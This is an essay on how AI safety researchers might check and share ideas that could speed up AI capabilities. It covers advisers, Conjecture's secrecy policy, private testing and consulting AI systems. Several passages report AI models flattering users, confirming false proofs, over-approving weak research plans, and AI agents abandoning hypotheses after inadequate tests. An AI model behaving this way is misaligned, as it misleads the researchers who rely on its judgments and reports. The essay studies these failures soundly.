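| Assume experts know a one-day idea | An honest account of one's expertise and how the idea arose | Dismissing something that experts missed or never adopted | Ideas outside one's own field |
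| Four-part test (Beren) | Large-scale experiments and a thorough literature search | Clearing early pieces of a new approach, or anything with a safety use | Challenging a colleague's claim to have a dangerous secret |
| Wait for others to publish (Byrnes) | A reason to think others will find and publish it in time | Delaying safety work that depends on it | Ideas that safety research can do without |
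| Draw a technology tree (Steiner) | A view of how AI will develop and who will use each discovery | Trusting a map that lacks an important link | Choosing between research projects |

None of the people who proposed these rules reported testing them, and no published test seems to exist. A fair test would need a large set of old ideas, written down before anyone knew how they would turn out, and judges who didn't recognise the ideas.

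RLHF gives a rough idea of how the rules would have performed, though one famous case proves very little. Someone who assumed that it wouldn't work would have been wrong. Beren's test would have exempted it because of its safety use. Byrnes's question would have been a reason to wait if Christiano is right that others would soon have tried it, but alignment researchers would then have lost their head start. Steiner calls RLHF the standard example of a technology that other people would like to use too. He also notes that most of them want it for the purpose Christiano had in mind, making an AI follow complicated human preferences.

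The best rule may also depend on who is using it. A forum member advising a newcomer said that anxious people tend to give too much weight to the dangers of sharing an idea, and enthusiastic people to the benefits. If so, an anxious researcher has more to gain from assuming that her idea doesn't work, and an enthusiastic one from asking who else would like to use it, though each will probably be more convinced by the rule that suits the other.

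## How can an idea be checked without spreading it?

Even with the rules of thumb, the interpretability researcher is guessing at things that someone else may already know or that an experiment could settle. She could ask an experienced engineer about her training trick, test it privately, or describe it to an AI system. Each option exposes the idea to one more person or puts it on one more computer, so what she learns has to justify the added risk of it spreading.

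### Asking an experienced practitioner

Suppose she gives the trick a 2% chance of working and describes it to someone who has spent years training large models. For illustration, this adviser approves 70% of the ideas that work and 10% of the ideas that fail. If the adviser approves hers, then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = 12.5\%$$

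If the adviser rejects the idea, the chance that it works falls to 0.7%. Out of 1,000 ideas like hers, 20 would work, and the adviser would approve 14 of those along with 98 that fail. An approved idea is still seven times as likely to fail as to work, but it is about six times as likely to work as she had thought, so she should guard it more carefully than before.

Few advisers are likely to be this good. The NLP experts did no better than chance at a similar task, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time about both kinds of idea would raise her 2% only to 3%. She should first ask whether anyone has tried the trick, and then whether it sounds promising, because she would learn more from what an adviser remembers than from an opinion. If the adviser says that a team tried it two years ago and the saving disappeared at a billion weights, she gets the result of an experiment she could never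 afford.

Most people with such memories work for companies that train large models, or used to. Conjecture's secrecy policy lists capabilities engineers among the riskier people to talk to, along with executives and public figures. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement may also be unable to tell the researcher that the company already uses the trick. A former employee may be a reasonable compromise, although their knowledge of the frontier goes out of date. An academic who studies optimisers is less likely to use the trick but knows mainly what companies have published.

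She could ask a specialist only about what she saw in her data. If the cancelling adjustments are a known artefact, the specialist can say so without hearing what she planned to do about them. But a good specialist will probably guess why she is asking. Conjecture treats it as hazardous even to reveal to outsiders its interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because that draws attention to the technique.

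Some people have nobody to ask. One forum member described working on a theory with an AI system's help and writing to experts, who never replied. The member wouldn't post the theory publicly in case it was good, and finally decided to write it up for peer review so that experts would have to evaluate it. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI helped Leahy discover how weak his copy of GPT-2 was.

### How Conjecture handles a secret

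An organisation can decide in advance who hears about an idea. Conjecture's policy covers this in more detail than most published discussions. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to certain groups, such as the staff of two alignment organisations, and anyone may know about a public one. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to everything. Leahy held this role when the company published the policy, which named three successors in case he couldn't do it.

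Before a project starts, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should. Then they choose a level. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. The training trick would start as a secret, because the policy lists a new technique for training networks faster among its examples of hazardous information.

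At Conjecture, an employee who wants to consult an outside adviser about a secret project first talks to the project leader, then gives every other member a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto even a unanimous decision. Before a secret project can become private, all the members and the coordinator must agree. Before it can become public, all the members must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others, as trusted outsiders but hadn't yet confirmed anyone.

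The policy makes it much easier to restrict access to an idea than to release it. That makes sense if leaks are the main danger, but a harmless idea can stay secret for a long time. The company reviews the policy every quarter and checks that the access lists are up to date, but the review doesn't require anyone to ask whether an idea still looks dangerous.

Conjecture keeps the lists short because a leak becomes more likely as more people know. If each person keeps every secret with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that nothing leaks is $q$ with a single adviser and $q^n$ with $n$ people. With 30 people, it is 74% if $q$ is 99% and 21% if $q$ is 95%.

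By the earlier figures, posting the trick publicly would lose the world about 40 minutes. If she instead tells one adviser who has a 5% chance of letting it slip, and a leak does as much harm as a post, the expected loss is about two minutes. That probably understates the risk, because an adviser is more likely to mention the trick to a colleague if it seems promising, and promising tricks are more likely to work.

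Under the policy, an employee may also discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it has a very small chance of improving capabilities and helps alignment. A 2% chance might be small enough, but the training trick does almost nothing for alignment.

### Trusted groups

Leake urged researchers to share ideas only in private with trusted colleagues, but admitted that no system existed for doing so. Chan replied that researchers could form working groups that stay together long enough to build trust, for instance as research organisations. Members would share their work internally, consider its side effects, and perhaps release it in stages. He said many people in alignment organisations already work this way. The interpretability researcher might show a result to her group first, then to a few outsiders, and publish it only if neither group objects.

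Beren thinks a small group of trusted insiders would get overloaded with requests to judge ideas. As a rough estimate, if 1,000 safety researchers each submitted two ideas a year and each idea took an hour to judge, ten reviewers would each spend five working weeks a year on reviews. That would be demanding for busy people but feasible. If each idea needed a full day for a proper literature search, the group would need about eight full-time staff.

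Beren also objects that the people a young field trusts at first are unlikely to supply most of the insights it needs. Einstein was a patent clerk, and Beren doubts that he could have discovered anything if physics professors at a few elite universities had kept the theoretical work of the time to themselves. This is a strong argument against restricting most research to insiders, but a weaker one against a group that only reviews ideas, because outsiders can still submit theirs. Still, reviewers who have worked together for years may share mistaken views, as Kwa's team at MIRI did until an outsider pointed them out.

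Another forum writer proposed that such a group publish an email address for capability ideas. Since this would attract cranks, each submission would have to include a working demonstration. That would reduce submissions, but people would have to test their ideas before getting advice. They would also be emailing working code, which is much easier to misuse than a description.

### Testing privately

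The interpretability researcher can test the trick herself without telling anyone else. She can train her small model with and without the cancelling adjustments, tune the ordinary optimiser as carefully as the new one, and repeat each run from several random starting points. These tests could reveal mundane failures, such as a recording artefact or a selection step that uses as much compute as it saves.

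She can also be too quick to give up on an idea. Suppose the trick works, but the benefit is only as large as the ordinary variation between runs (one standard deviation). She trains $n$ models with each method and counts the trick as a success only if the improvement is so large that chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. The chance that she detects the real benefit is then roughly

$$P(\text{detect}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n/2} - 1.645\right)$$

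where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This comes to 34% with three runs of each method and 82% with 13. If the trick fails the smaller test, her estimate should fall only from 2% to 1.4%, but if it fails the larger one, it should fall to about 0.4%. If the trick really halved the cost of training, she would probably notice with far fewer runs.

A researcher testing her own idea should decide what would count as failure before she sees the results. Scientists often register their predictions publicly for this reason, but that would reveal her idea. She could instead publish a cryptographic hash of her prediction, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long, detailed text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches.

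niplav, a forum writer, and a co-author sketched a scheme that uses such hashes to reward silence. A researcher who thinks of something dangerous writes a detailed description and sends only the hash to a central body. If somebody else publishes the idea later, the researcher reveals the description, and the body checks it against the hash, judges how dangerous the idea is and pays a reward. The researcher can also ask for an interim payment before then, but has to show the body the description to get it. The reward would be higher for more dangerous ideas and longer silences, and lower if several people had registered the same idea.

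The two named the scheme "Bad IDEA" because they thought it would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity, though they expected the opposite for AI capabilities. Their main worry was that it would pay people to look for dangerous ideas. The body's judgements could eventually give the field a record, which it now lacks, of how often people's fears were justified.

A small test is least informative about how the trick would perform on large models. Suppose the researcher trains models with one million, three million and ten million weights, and finds that the trick speeds up training by factors of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. If the factor keeps falling by 0.2 each time the model roughly triples in size, the speed-up will be gone at about 300 million weights. But measurement error could easily make the decline look twice as steep as it is. If the factor actually falls from 1.6 by 0.1 per step,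 some of the speed-up will remain until about ten billion weights. The trend also might not continue in a straight line. Her results could therefore fit both a trick that is useless for large models and one that a company would gladly use.

Chan's objection that such tests are basically capabilities work still applies when the test is private. The test may take a researcher away from interpretability for weeks, and a success would leave her with working code and tempt her to carry on. But capabilities research matters because of its effect on AI systems, and a secret experiment doesn't make anyone else's systems more powerful. Beren's argument is stronger when the test is short, because a researcher who never tests her ideas will go on overrating them. If a Conjecture employee isn't sure whether an experiment is hazardous, the company can set up a secret project to find out.

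She can partly answer Chan's objection by limiting the test to, say, one week and 30 runs. She should also know what she would do with the result. If the trick fails a fair test, she can stop guarding it and trust her next idea a little less. If it succeeds, she has a reason to restrict access to the code and look for an adviser.

A private test can still leak. A university's shared computers may keep logs, and colleagues may be able to open a researcher's code. Conjecture warns that computers often record written material without the writer's knowledge, and that a shared document can preserve deleted text in its editing history. It therefore tells staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud and keep them out of writing where possible, but running an experiment requires writing code.

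### Asking an AI system

Language models draw on far more papers than any adviser has read, and they answer immediately. But they tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Chatbots have convinced some users that they made a discovery, and by September 2025 this was common enough that someone wrote a guide for them, the forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. It lists AI among the fields where the problem is especially likely. Its warning signs include a discussion of more than eight turns and a model that treats the user's doubts as evidence that the discovery is real.

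The post advises users to open a new account or switch off the model's memory, and to submit the idea without saying whose it is. They should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. If the new model's answer is critical, they should not take it back to the first model, whose reply may persuade them to dismiss the criticism.

Research on sycophancy supports much of this advice. The finding in the title of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) explains why a fresh account helps. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding that models are more sycophantic when a user offers feedback in conversation than when the same exchange looks like an evaluation task. It also reports that models change their answers 46% of the time when a user merely asks "Are you sure?" So a researcher learns very little if a model withdraws its criticism when she questions it.

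A researcher who asks a model to check the arithmetic on her whiteboard should be particularly careful. The test set *BrokenMath* (2025) contains mathematical theorems altered to make them false, and some models wrote convincing proofs of them instead of finding the error. She would do better to ask the model to look for a mistake than to confirm that her calculation is right.

The amount of flattery a technical question attracts is uncertain. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise across modern models, but mostly on subjects that call for social interpretation, so a question about optimisers may attract less. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, so percentages from different studies may measure different things. They also pointed out that none of this research tests how people perceive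 the answers.

Models approve too many ideas even when there is nobody to flatter. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Ho who estimated algorithmic progress) removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference and asked 12 models whether each research plan was sound. They counted a plan as strong if the conference's reviewers had given the paper a high score for soundness. The models approved 91.8% of the strong plans, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the strong plans and 19.9% of the weak ones, with GPT-5.4 rejecting every plan.

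A sound plan is one that can test its hypothesis, so these rates don't measure whether models can tell if an idea works. If the same rates did apply to her trick, its 2% chance would change as follows:

| Who judges the trick | Chance it works after approval | Chance it works after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser in the earlier example | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Average model, ordinary instructions | 2.5% | 0.6% |
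| Average model, strict instructions | 3.6% | 1.6% |

With ordinary instructions, she learns almost nothing from a model's approval of her trick, but about as much from its rejection as she would from the adviser's. She can therefore use a model to find reasons to drop an idea, as long as she ignores its encouragement. Some models are better than average, and with the strict instructions, approval from Claude Opus 4.6 would raise her 2% to about 4.6%. Newer models may do better still, since Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of most experimental results in Bansal and colleagues' tests.

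Models also have trouble recognising that an idea is old. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models given related papers rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5. No model correctly gave any idea the lowest rating, "not novel". *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that models consistently rated research questions written by other models as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. A model that overrates both the soundness and the novelty of the training trick would make it look more dangerous than it is.

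Asking several models may not solve this. According to *IdeaScientist* (2026), AI judges can disagree with each other, prefer their own writing and reward style. So she may get a higher rating for the same idea if she has a model polish her description first. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of ideas with those of 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. None of the correlations exceeded 0.35, and the models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them much better, so such training may correct part of the problem.

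A reader of the forum post suggested asking a model for earlier work on the same idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, because models are too willing to call something novel. The interpretability researcher can read any paper the model finds to see whether it describes her trick, but she can't check a general assurance that the trick is new.

A researcher who asks a company's hosted model about her idea has to send the idea to that company. Depending on the terms of her account, the company may keep the text, let some employees read it or use it to train later models. She would need to check those terms first, and the company can change them. If the provider is one of the companies she fears would use the idea, she may be disclosing it to them by checking it this way. She can avoid this by running a freely downloadable model on her own computer, though it may be less capable.

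### When AI agents can run the experiments

AI systems can now run experiments in addition to giving opinions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the model worked as an agent that wrote and ran its own code. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model usage credit, and additional computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

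The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the hypotheses were true. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

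There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. An agent that tests the training trick could therefore make the same error as in the three-run example and report that the trick doesn't work after barely testing it. The researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the number of runs and the standard for success herself.

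Her question is also much easier than theirs, because an agent would only have to measure whether a given change reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks of this kind on which agents reportedly outperformed people, including a search for settings that would train a small language model faster. An agent could probably run her first experiment well, and she might need only an afternoon to set it up instead of two weeks to write the code. Beren's explanation for why people don't test their ideas was that experiments are fiddly and slow, and much of that would no longer apply. However, if she uses a company's model, she gives the company a working version of the trick as well as a description.

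The same tools are available to anyone who hears about her idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. By the company's own count, its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since counting began in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.

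A company will test a stranger's idea if its chance of working, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of the test. If a working trick would save the company $1 million and a test costs $50,000, the idea needs at least a 5% chance of working. If AI agents reduce the cost to $5,000, it needs only 0.5%. A safety researcher's idea with a 2% chance of working would then be worth testing, though it wasn't at the higher cost. So as tests get cheaper, it becomes less reassuring that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can try.

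The companies haven't automated every step between a forum post and a large model, though. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas to pursue, and over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Before an improvement reaches one of the company's main models, researchers also have to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and combine it with everything else in the training run. Computing power limits how much of this they can do. With agents, anyone can run a small first test cheaply, but only large companies can afford the large test that follows.

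Easier testing also makes it more likely that someone else will soon find the trick, which reduces the harm she could do by sharing it. Under the hyperbolic growth discussed earlier, that harm is proportional to how long others would otherwise take to find it. If agents make a company five times as likely to try her idea and cut the time until someone else finds it from three months to one, the expected harm rises by about two-thirds. If they cut that time to two weeks instead, the expected harm falls slightly.
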